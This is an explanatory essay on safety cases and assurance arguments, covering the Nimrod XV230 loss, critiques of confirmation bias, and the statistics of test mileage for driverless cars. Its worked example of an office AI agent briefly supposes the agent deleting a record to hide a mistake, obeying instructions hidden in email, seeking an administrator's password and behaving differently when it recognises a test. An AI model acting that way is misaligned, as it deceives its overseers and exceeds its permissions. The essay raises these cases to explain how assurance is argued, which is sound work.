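# Assurance arguments for advanced AI and their limits

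## What an assurance argument is, and how a reason differs from a guarantee

An assurance argument gives reasons and evidence for believing that a system will behave acceptably. When the argument is about safety, engineers call the written version a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a convincing, understandable and valid case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or reliability. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government researchers have been trying to work out what one would look like for an AI model.

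In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby divides an assurance case into a claim that states a property of the system, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Outside assurance cases, the argument is the part most often missing. A developer can hand over ten thousand pages of test logs without explaining why they bear on whether the system is safe.

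Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the case must state the conditions under which the argument holds (its scope), and that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. They also want the top claim to describe an outcome, rather than a process such as "We ran the best available tests". A system can pass those tests and still be dangerous. In their illustrative sketch for an AI model, "unacceptable risk" means a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

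In a much smaller example, a company installs an AI system in its sales office to answer routine email and update the customer database. The system is an agent, meaning that it repeatedly observes its surroundings (a new message, the current state of a record) and chooses actions (a reply, an edit). Its autonomy is the extent to which it chooses those actions without step-by-step human direction. The agent has little autonomy if a clerk approves every database command, and a good deal if it works through the night's inbox alone. The company wants to claim that the agent will not delete customer records.

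As worded, the claim is too vague to check. The company needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It specifies that no action of the agent may remove a row from the customer table during ordinary sales-office work over the coming year. It then breaks this top claim into three narrower ones. The agent will not delete a record because an employee's request was ambiguous, delete one by accident during another job, such as merging duplicates, or obey an instruction to delete that an outsider has hidden in an email. The company can look for evidence that bears directly on each of these claims.

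Engineers often draw such a structure as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, rectangles hold the claims, called goals, and circles cite the items of evidence, called solutions. A parallelogram between two levels of goals holds the strategy, which is the reasoning that connects them. For the office agent, it might read "argument over each way a deletion could come about". Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. Every branch should lead down to evidence. The current edition, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), also lets a reviewer attach a challenge to any part of the diagram and mark that part as defeated. The working group cautions that using the notation does not make an argument true.

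### From reactor licences to AI developers

Older safety law mostly prescribed specific actions. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) quotes British regulations of 1965 that forbade using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Other laws set a goal and left the method open. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely, without listing the parts or describing the fence. Safety cases grew out of this goal-setting tradition, in which the regulator says what the operator must achieve and the operator has to argue that it has done so.

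Nuclear power was the first industry to adopt safety cases. The Windscale fire of 1957, in which a plutonium production pile burned for several hours, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required a licence for every plant, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965.

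The practice then spread in response to accidents. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and an environmental disaster occurred at Seveso in Italy two years later. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British regulations made manufacturers assess their own major hazards in a written safety report. The offshore oil industry changed only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996.

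The documents also changed over the same period. Since the 1970s, they have had to include an explicit argument for how the design and the checks combine to make the system safe. People began organising that argument as a hierarchy of claims in the 1990s.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is less clear how well they work. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and found that safety cases were accepted best practice. They also reported criticism that poor safety cases had encouraged box-ticking, and called for research into whether the approach is effective. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that it is, although most practitioners think it works.

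AI developers came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will measure and what it will do about them. A framework covers all of a company's advanced models, whereas a safety case covers one system. *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 plan by the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that Anthropic's policy then included "affirmative cases" for more capable models and that Google DeepMind's listed a "safety case with red team validation". A red team is a group of people whose job is to break the safety measures. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute acknowledged that they did not yet know how to write robust arguments for the safety of such models, and so could not yet write full and correct safety cases.

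### Deductive and inductive steps

Each step in an argument connects lower claims to a higher one. In a deductive step, if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. In an inductive step, the lower claims strongly support the higher one, but it could still be false.

The three lower claims about the office agent do not cover every case. Suppose the agent garbles a record and then deletes it to hide the mistake. Nobody made an ambiguous request, the deletion was deliberate, and no outsider asked for it. All three lower claims are true even though the top claim is false, so the inference from them to the top claim is inductive.

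In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend repairing a step like this with a "side claim", here that the list of ways is complete. If a deletion can happen only in the listed ways, and none of them happens, then no deletion happens, so the step is now deductive. The company still has to show that the list is complete, which may be hard, but the assumption is now explicit and a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible, and want engineers to acknowledge the gap openly where it is not.

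A reason justifies more confidence in a conclusion, but new information can outweigh it. A guarantee demonstrates that a conclusion holds in every situation covered by the stated premises. Even an assurance case built entirely from deductive steps rests on evidence, which supplies reasons rather than a guarantee. Rushby wrote in 2015 that assurance "cannot provide an absolute guarantee", because engineers have finite resources and the circumstances a system might face are potentially infinite.

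A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the support for a claim is inadequate but leave open whether it is true.

### A thousand clean test runs

If the company runs the agent 1,000 times on a copy of its database, using realistic email, and no record disappears, that result is a reason to believe the claim. The strength of that reason depends on several things the company can't determine from the test log.

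Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar case, modelled on practice in the nuclear industry, where random tests support a claim about reliability. They require the evidence to show N successive runs without failure, and no other failures. "Passed N tests" is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored. They also require support for further claims: that the means of judging each run (the test oracle) is sound, that the testers followed a sound procedure, that they tested the software the company will actually use, and that the statistical model relating tests to reliability applies, which requires the tests to resemble real use.

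Each of these can go wrong in the sales office. If the oracle is a script that counts rows before and after, it will miss a run in which the agent deletes one customer and adds another. If none of the test emails contained a hidden instruction, the runs provide little evidence about emails that do. Unlike a valve or a relay, an AI agent might also recognise a test and behave differently in one.

There is also the question of how likely the same evidence would have been if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several measures of the weight of evidence. A popular one, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

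(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The result is near 1 when the evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, and near 0 when the evidence would be about as likely either way. An agent that never deletes anything will always produce 1,000 clean runs. One that deletes a record in every hundredth run, on average, would almost never produce them, but one that does so once in 10,000 runs would produce them about nine times in ten. The measure is only about 0.05 when the claim is compared with that last possibility. So the company has excellent evidence against frequent deletions but almost none against rare ones. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally advise putting actual numbers into the formula, because they think an informal judgement of high, medium or low gives most of the benefit.

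If the agent deletes a record on its first day of real work, that rebuts the claim. Replacing the underlying model the week after the tests undercuts the support for the claim, because the 1,000 runs tested the previous model. The new model may still behave perfectly well.

### A proof that the account has no power to delete

The company now changes the account the agent uses to access the database. The new account can read records, add records and edit the notes attached to them, but it has no delete command. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the database and the account, and proves the claim for that model.

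To prove this, let *R*ₜ be the set of customer records after the agent's *t*-th command. Reading a record or editing its notes leaves the set unchanged, and adding a record enlarges it, so *R*ₜ is contained in *R*ₜ₊₁ whatever the next command is. Repeating this step shows that every record present at the start or added later is still present after any number of further commands.

This is a guarantee in the sense given above. It covers sequences of commands that no tester would have thought to try, and it holds whatever the agent's motives. Even if the agent is confused, tricked by an outsider, or misaligned (acting on aims its developers or users would reject), the model contains no delete command for it to issue. Autonomy also matters less here, because an agent that chooses its own steps still cannot add a command to the list, even if it reaches situations the thousand runs never sampled.

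The proof assumes that the model describes the company's actual system. This means that the database software enforces permissions as specified in the model, nobody changes those permissions, the agent has no other route to the records, and no other person or program deletes records in response to what the agent does. Any of these assumptions could be false. The agent might find an administrator's password in a shared folder, or email a colleague in IT to ask for a record's removal. A nightly clean-up job might delete the record of every customer whose notes contain the word "closed", which would let an agent that can edit notes delete customer records. In each case, the proof would be correct and the theorem true of the model, but a customer's record could still be deleted from the actual system.

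This is why a proof about a model is only a reason for believing something about the system in the world. The full argument has two premises. The first is that if the system matches the model, the agent cannot delete a record, and the second is that the system does match the model. Together they imply that the agent cannot delete a record. Mathematics establishes the first premise. The company has to support the second through observation, such as reading the configuration, checking whether a delete command fails, and searching for stray passwords, and later observations can overturn what it finds. Bloomfield and Rushby treat an assurance argument as an approximation to a valid proof, with premises that are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain and a conclusion that is therefore at best plausible.

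Small doubts about premises add up. If the company is 99 per cent sure of each of the four parts listed above, and the four are independent, its confidence that all of them hold is the product, about 96 per cent. If they are not independent, the total doubt is at most the sum of the four doubts, 4 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a fragment of an AI safety case with seven components. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3 per cent in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve for judgements about uncertain future events. Such calculations also deserve some suspicion. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all 12 of the more elaborate methods it examined for calculating confidence could be made to give implausible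 results.

The proof still leaves the company much better off than the tests did, because an administrator can look up whether an account has permission to delete, whereas an agent's response to emails that no one has written yet can't be looked up. It also helps that the proof concerns a short list of permissions, since the AI model's behaviour would be far harder to describe mathematically.

### Verification and validation

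Both the test runs and the proof are attempts at verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that meeting the specification gives the outcome people want. The company's specification forbids the agent to remove a row from the customer table, but an agent that wipes ten years of notes from a customer's record and leaves the row with only a name has complied. The sales staff would rightly say they had lost the customer's record. More testing or a better proof against the same specification would not reveal this problem, so someone has to ask the staff what they would miss.

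The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, DO-178C, concentrate on whether software meets its requirements, and set 71 objectives for the most critical software. A separate document, ARP 4754A, deals with whether those requirements are safe. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to software that correctly implemented faulty system requirements.

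### When to stop looking for doubts

If new information can always outweigh a reason, the company needs a way to decide when its case is good enough. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, borrows a standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A belief meets this standard when no new information would overturn it or, more realistically, when nobody can imagine any that would.

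A conclusion can be true and still not meet the standard. Rushby uses an example from Bertrand Russell, in which someone reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. It is two o'clock, and looking at a clock is normally a good way to tell the time, but the person is right only by luck. A company is in the same position if it tested last month's version of its agent and then installed a new version that happens to be equally safe.

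Meeting the standard requires a deliberate search for defeaters. Once someone raises one, the company must either show that it does not undermine the argument or change the system or the argument to deal with it. The password in the shared folder requires a change to the system. If an employee reports that the agent deleted a record, but the audit log shows that a colleague did it, that defeater is itself defeated. The company cannot rule out an undiscovered bug in the database's permission code, but it can examine the possibility, judge it small and knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby think a case can be sound with residual doubts of this kind, but not if somebody noticed a doubt and nobody dealt with it, or if there is reason to suspect that there are other doubts nobody has found.

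Searching for defeaters is hard, partly because people writing a safety case usually want it to succeed. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories, which give reviewers a starting point. But a list can tempt a team to raise a dozen easy objections and answer them all to look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that such superficial defeaters inflate confidence. It recommends recording the rationale for each doubt, the rationale for dismissing it, and how severe and likely it is, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

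Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the office agent, that team would try to show that the agent can delete customer records. One working route to a deletion would be enough, so the team would not need to dispute the results of the thousand clean runs or find a flaw in the proof.

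## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

The Royal Air Force had a finished safety case for its Nimrod MR2, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, when one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The aircraft had just refuelled in flight. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board.

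Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that the fire began in a compartment low in the fuselage, the No. 7 tank dry bay, when fuel met a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which retells the episode for people who write safety cases today, describes the route. Fuel left through a blow-off valve ahead of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and re-entered through joints and seals. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, so on this account no part of the aircraft failed. (The second most likely source, a leaking fuel coupling, would have been a failure.)

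The danger came from a combination of equipment installed over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an additional air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

A safety case should have found that combination, and regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In his executive summary, Haddon-Cave calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He judged that if the three organisations had drawn up the case with proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would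 not have been lost.

### From the hazard list to the signature

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved thought they were documenting something they already knew.

Thirty years of flying is only weak evidence against rare failures, as with the office agent's thousand clean runs. The early flights also took place before the later modifications and the heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so much of the evidence came from what was in effect a different aircraft. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had not caused alarm, and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004.

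The assumption affected how carefully people checked facts. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong about the bay, the duct or the fuel system:

| Recorded in the safety case | True of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight |
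| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight by 2006 |

A fire in the bay needed fuel and a hot surface, and it became catastrophic if nothing put it out. The safety case was wrong about all three, and each error made the aircraft look safer than it was. Its leak rate of one per million flying hours, taken at face value, was far too low. At that rate, 30 leaks in a year would require more than 3,000 aircraft flying without a break. The safety case also omitted the overflow route, although earlier refuelling flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and re-enter the fuselage further back.

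The hazard list included a fire involving the duct, Hazard H73. BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning nobody had finished assessing it. About 40 per cent of all the hazards were open and 30 per cent unclassified. In Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team signed off the work, as did QinetiQ, which had not read any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

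The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to a press report copied to an aviation forum, the team's leader later told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and admitted that the grade should have been higher. These ratings combine severity with likelihood, so a low enough likelihood can make even a catastrophic hazard look acceptable. The likelihood here was based on the mistaken picture of the bay.

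The reasoning was roughly that the fleet had flown for 30 years and was therefore safe, so the hazards still open were probably minor and the team could close them on paper. The closed list then served as proof that the fleet was safe, which the argument had assumed from the start. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the process would have stopped at the handover, because H73 was a known doubt that nobody had resolved.

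Several ordinary checks should have exposed the errors before anyone needed to judge the argument as a whole:

- Aircrew could have corrected the statement about when the duct was in use, but hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, knew that the safety case existed.
- Maintenance staff could have corrected the leak rate. Chapter 13 of the review notes that managers did not monitor trends in leaks or analyse past duct failures.
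- Anyone who inspected the bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression system.
- The duct rupture on XV227 happened while the safety case was still in preparation, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".
- The project team's own safety plan called for oversight that it did not provide. The team gave the management of the task to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

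Haddon-Cave also blamed the setting these people worked in. After a 1998 defence review, the logistics organisation responsible for the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years while repeatedly reorganising, and safety was no longer the top priority.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns he shared, thought the top claim should be that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and that writers should point out any risks not yet controlled well enough.

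### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks poor workmanship is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that the task of making a case for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for a conclusion one already favours and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will collect different facts from one who has to show that it is dangerous, and may interpret the same facts differently. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's, although she was criticising safety cases in general.

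She proposes reversing the assignment, so that safety engineers look for ways the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, an analyst would have started from a fire in the dry bay and worked backwards, asking what in the bay is hot enough to ignite fuel, when it is that hot, and where fuel could come from, including from outside the bay. Those questions lead to the aircrew, the leak records and the refuelling valve. Someone trying to complete a list of mitigations has much less reason to look there.

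The usual defence of structured arguments is that they make assumptions visible, so that other people can challenge them. The Nimrod safety case partly supports this. "A suppression system protects this bay" is a specific, written claim that a mechanic could have refuted in minutes. Had it remained an unstated belief, nobody would have known to check. But writing an assumption down helps only if reviewers read the document, and in this case they didn't. Kelly accepts this limit in an article on the failings of safety cases, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises. He argues that the approach cannot work without someone skilled enough to challenge the claims, and that organisations often overlook that skill.

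A well-drawn diagram can even discourage people from challenging a safety case. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned that there is "a false comfort in complexity".

It is less clear whether reviewers pick up the bias from authors. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that regulators come to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence instead of acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why the people who assess civil aircraft do not then have the same bias. Another message described companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation assessors and in safety-case proceedings, and reported no sign of systematic bias in the assessors. These are professional impressions, and nobody in the exchange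 offered a measurement. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic about authors, citing research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

If that is right, telling authors to be objective will not be enough, and someone else must be assigned to try to prove them wrong. An organisation can adopt Leveson's remedy and still write a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase combines the two, as does the dissenting report required by OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for safety cases.

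### Fallacies in published safety arguments

The Nimrod was one badly managed project, so it cannot show how common faulty reasoning is. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases that had not been involved in an accident. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that were organised clearly enough for non-specialists to follow. These argued for the safety of a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and a single air traffic system for all European airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

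They agreed on 29 fallacies in the argument about vertical separation, 14 in the one about European airspace and only two in the one about the waste store. The most common fallacy was irrelevant support for a claim, which accounted for 16 of the 29. In one example, the claim to have direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid rested on four premises, only one of which was relevant. The others stated that various parts of the training programme had been specified, which doesn't show that the specifications were any good. Almost all of the 16 repeated a single faulty inference, so the count exaggerates the variety of mistakes.

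Vague or misleading language was the next most common problem, with ten instances across the two airspace arguments. Omission of key evidence was the only fallacy found in all three documents. The European airspace argument also contained a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are. It covered the safety of each region but left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Anyone making the same mistake would miss the cause of the Nimrod's fire, in which a valve and a duct each worked as designed.

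The reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the vertical separation argument, partly because one of them stopped recording the repeated inference after the first few instances. Each found two cases of ambiguous language, with no overlap. A single careful reader will therefore miss many problems.

Greenwell and colleagues used this exercise and five existing catalogues to compile a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and mathematical fallacies. One of the fallacies, arguing from ignorance, includes concluding that all credible hazards are known because there is no evidence of others. That inference is legitimate only if someone has searched thoroughly for other hazards.

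The researchers left out wishful thinking, because authors are very unlikely to write it down, and assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception. Both decisions are reasonable for a checklist for written arguments, but they limit how much the checklist would have helped with the Nimrod. "Safe anyway" was a shared attitude. The claim that the aircraft had a suppression system was a factual error in a step that could have been logical, so a reviewer needs to inspect the aircraft as well as the reasoning.

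The study examined the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe. It also covered only three documents, two of them preliminary, so it cannot give a rate for safety cases in general.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson's paper attracted particular attention for stating that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson's review calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of safety cases. Britain imposed them on offshore operators because the Piper Alpha disaster had shown how dangerous the work was, so one would expect more accidents there than in safer industries whether or not safety cases help. A fairer test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

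Nobody seems to have run such a test. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, which makes their judgment more credible. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a serious risk.

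Habli and his co-authors also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no company wants to pay for assuring the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so the practical choice is between safety cases and other uses of the same money, such as following detailed prescriptive standards. They propose that researchers observe how engineers write safety cases, and then test rival explanations of what the work changes, including the possibility that it does harm.

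## Driverless cars: what test mileage shows and how a standard judges the argument

The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case treated 30 years of flying as if it proved the aircraft was safe. Researchers can use statistics to calculate how much a clean record shows about safety, and they have done so in detail for driverless cars. To show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a developer can let them drive and count the miles and crashes, but this is difficult because the worst crashes are rare.

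### The limit a clean record supports

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be remarkable luck. To find the largest *p* that the record leaves plausible, set the probability of that luck at 5 per cent:

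(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This value is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the limit is very close to 3/*n*.

For the office agent's 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.00299, or about one failure in 334 runs. If the company then uses the agent a million times, its test results are compatible with as many as 3,000 deletions. Lowering the limit to one expected deletion in a million uses would take about three million clean runs.

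The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test series in 20 would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for a period without failure should give even odds that it will do so for the same period again. By this calculation, the office agent has a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000 clean runs and about a one in 1,000 chance of another million.

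### 275 million miles

Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This distance is three divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

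Human drivers would have had three deaths on average over 275 million miles. The demonstration compares that figure with zero deaths for driverless cars, so a single fatal crash would make it fail. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for two more demanding tests that allow for failures, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
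|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than this (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

An estimate that precise requires about 96 observed deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The mileage in the last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Detecting a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, while detecting a much larger reduction would take far fewer than 11 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

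Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, focused tests of hardware and software, and pilot studies, under regulations that change as evidence comes in. Even then, they thought some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

### Failures rarer than fatal crashes

Aviation sets a harder target, commonly requiring that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without such a failure.

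In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) analyzed a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would be too little data for a good estimate.

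Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system whose total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while its average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's record of bugs and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 of them to reach the required reliability, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

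Littlewood and Strigini found that combining other kinds of evidence with testing raises confidence, but not enough to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion. Suppose a development method has produced a good enough system in all *n* of its past projects. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 91 per cent after nine successes. Having separate teams write the same program helps less than one might hope, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A proof still depends on how well its model matches the real system.

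Civil aviation authorities gave up on numerical failure rates for software and relied on good engineering practice. British nuclear guidelines told operators never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. The nuclear approach seems more honest, since it makes designers compensate for reliability they can't demonstrate.

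### What the mileage figures assume

All of these figures assume that trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use.

Cars in a fleet share their software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them. A flood or a power cut could also affect dozens at once. Ten million miles on the same few streets provide less information than ten million on varied roads. In both situations, there are fewer independent trials than the mileage would suggest.

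Developers also keep changing the software. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired system for a long time. Restarting the mileage count after every update would make it impossible to show much about a regularly updated car. Adding up miles from successive versions avoids that problem, but requires assuming that no update made the car more dangerous.

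A December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that the developer could already justify. This is more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's question because nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. The writer and colleagues found that strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends so much on confidence before it.

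Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Test miles on dry city streets, for example, are little help in predicting how a car will perform in snow. The problem is worse with AI models that recognise tests, because they may behave differently in real use.

### UL 4600

If mileage cannot establish safety before release, a developer needs an argument that combines mileage with other evidence. In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for judging such arguments. It covers machines that operate without human supervision. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions self-driving cars, mining and farming vehicles, and small drones.

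The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a safety case built from claims and provides long lists of prompts, or matters the case should address. UL's announcement of the standard (2020) lists topics that include risk analysis, the design process, testing, engineers' software tools, validation of the vehicle's autonomy, the integrity of its data, and its interactions with people.

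The standard's prompts help to prevent gaps like the one in the office agent's list of ways to lose a record, because they collect hazards that many people have thought of, including some that a team working alone might miss. But a team may treat the prompts as a complete list and stop looking for other hazards.

An assessor uses the standard to examine the safety case. For each prompt that applies, they look for an argument with evidence, or a good reason to leave the matter out, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Developers also assess their own work. The second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) revised the requirements for assessment and replaced the term "self-audit" with "self-assessment".

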